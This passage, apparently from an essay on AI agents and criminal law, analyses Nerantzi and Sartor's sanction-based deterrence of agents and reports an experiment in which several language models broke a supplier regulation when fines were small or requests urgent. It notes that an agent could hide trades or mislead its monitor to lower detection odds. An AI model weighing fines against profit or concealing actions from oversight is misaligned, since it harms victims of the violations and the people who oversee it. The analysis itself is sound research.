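Nerantzi and Sartor propose building sanctions into an agent's calculations. They argue that some AI agents could closely fit Becker's model of the rational, self-interested criminal, though most people don't. Such an agent, which they call a *machina economicissima*, chooses whichever action has the highest expected value for its user, so a large enough expected sanction will stop it from breaking the law. It doesn't need to understand guilt for this to work, and since it has no moral rights, deterring it this way wrongs nobody.

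In their example, a trading agent can earn 10 units by manipulating a market or 2 by trading honestly. Manipulation has a 20% chance of being detected, and detection would reduce the payoff by 2 units through lost reputation. The expected value of manipulation is (0.2 × 8) + (0.8 × 10) = 9.6, so the agent manipulates the market. If the agent also has to count a sanction of 100 units upon detection, the value becomes (0.2 × −92) + (0.8 × 10) = −10.4, and it trades honestly. Any sanction above 38 units would have the same effect.

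Nerantzi and Sartor want the sanction to exceed both the victim's loss and the offender's gain, because criminal law aims to prevent the act altogether. They would not make it infinite, partly because an otherwise criminal act may be justified in an emergency. They also discuss a *machina legalis*, an agent that treats the law as a command, and a hybrid that would never commit the gravest crimes but would attach a heavy penalty to lesser ones when deciding how to act. The self-interested version has the advantage of using a single calculation for criminal and civil law.

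The plan has a serious weakness if the agent can affect the chance of detection. With the sanction at 100, manipulation becomes profitable again once that chance falls below about 8%. At 5%, manipulation is worth 4.9 units, more than twice as much as honest trading. The agent therefore has a reason to hide its trades or mislead its monitor. Developers could have the agent count the full sanction whether or not anyone detects the crime, but then the sanction works much more like a prohibition.

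Someone must also choose the size of the sanction. A user who wants profitable crimes will set it too low, so the law would have to set the value or require its inspection. Current agents built on language models also generally have no explicit table of values in which to enter a sanction. Nerantzi and Sartor acknowledged in 2024 that agents of the kind they describe were still rare and mostly confined to laboratories and universities.

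The Max Planck Institute for the Study of Crime, Security and Law is continuing this work in a project on AI crime, which should lead to a book in 2027 or 2028. The institute expects people to build a compliance mechanism into their agents, possibly an "AI deterrence formula" based on the economic theory of crime. Leaving it out would be a fairly clear omission to punish, but only once a working mechanism exists.

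### Do fines deter current agents?

Okamoto and colleagues' experiment gives some indication of how language models respond to threatened fines. They had 12 models act as a company's purchasing assistant and choose a supplier of toner cartridges. A regulation required the supplier to have an environmental certificate, but the cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800.

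When the prompt stated only that the regulation required certified suppliers, 10 of the 12 models complied every time. Adding that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400 reduced compliance in several models, including Gemini 3 Flash (from 100% to 34%) and Gemma 4 (from 100% to 48%), but five models still complied every time. Gemini 3 Flash returned to 100% when the fine was $7,200 and an audit was likely.

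Becker's theory explains why Gemini broke the rule when the fine was small, since the saving was greater than the expected fine. It does not explain why the same model obeyed when the prompt mentioned no fine. Okamoto and colleagues compare this with a study of Israeli daycare centres, where more parents came late after the centres introduced a small fine, apparently because they saw it as a price. For these models, a command with no sanction was safer than a weak sanction. This is evidence against giving language models a list of penalties for crimes, but it is only an indirect test of Nerantzi and Sartor's plan, because the sanctions were not part of the models' goals.

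News of enforcement also had a large effect. When the prompt presented the regulation less forcefully and the fine was small, Grok 4.1 Fast complied only 8% of the time, but this rose to 92% when it was told that another company had been fined. Publicising real prosecutions might therefore influence some agents directly, as well as the people who use them.

Deadlines, by contrast, reduced compliance. Under the same weak wording and small fine, no model complied more than 9% of the time when an employee said the purchase was urgent. An instruction to follow all laws whatever the user asked helped most models, but only Qwen 3.5 Flash returned to full compliance. Okamoto and colleagues recommend sending rushed requests to a human reviewer. This would prevent some violations, but if the reviewer knowingly approved an illegal purchase, prosecutors could point to a person who had the knowledge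 that many offences require.
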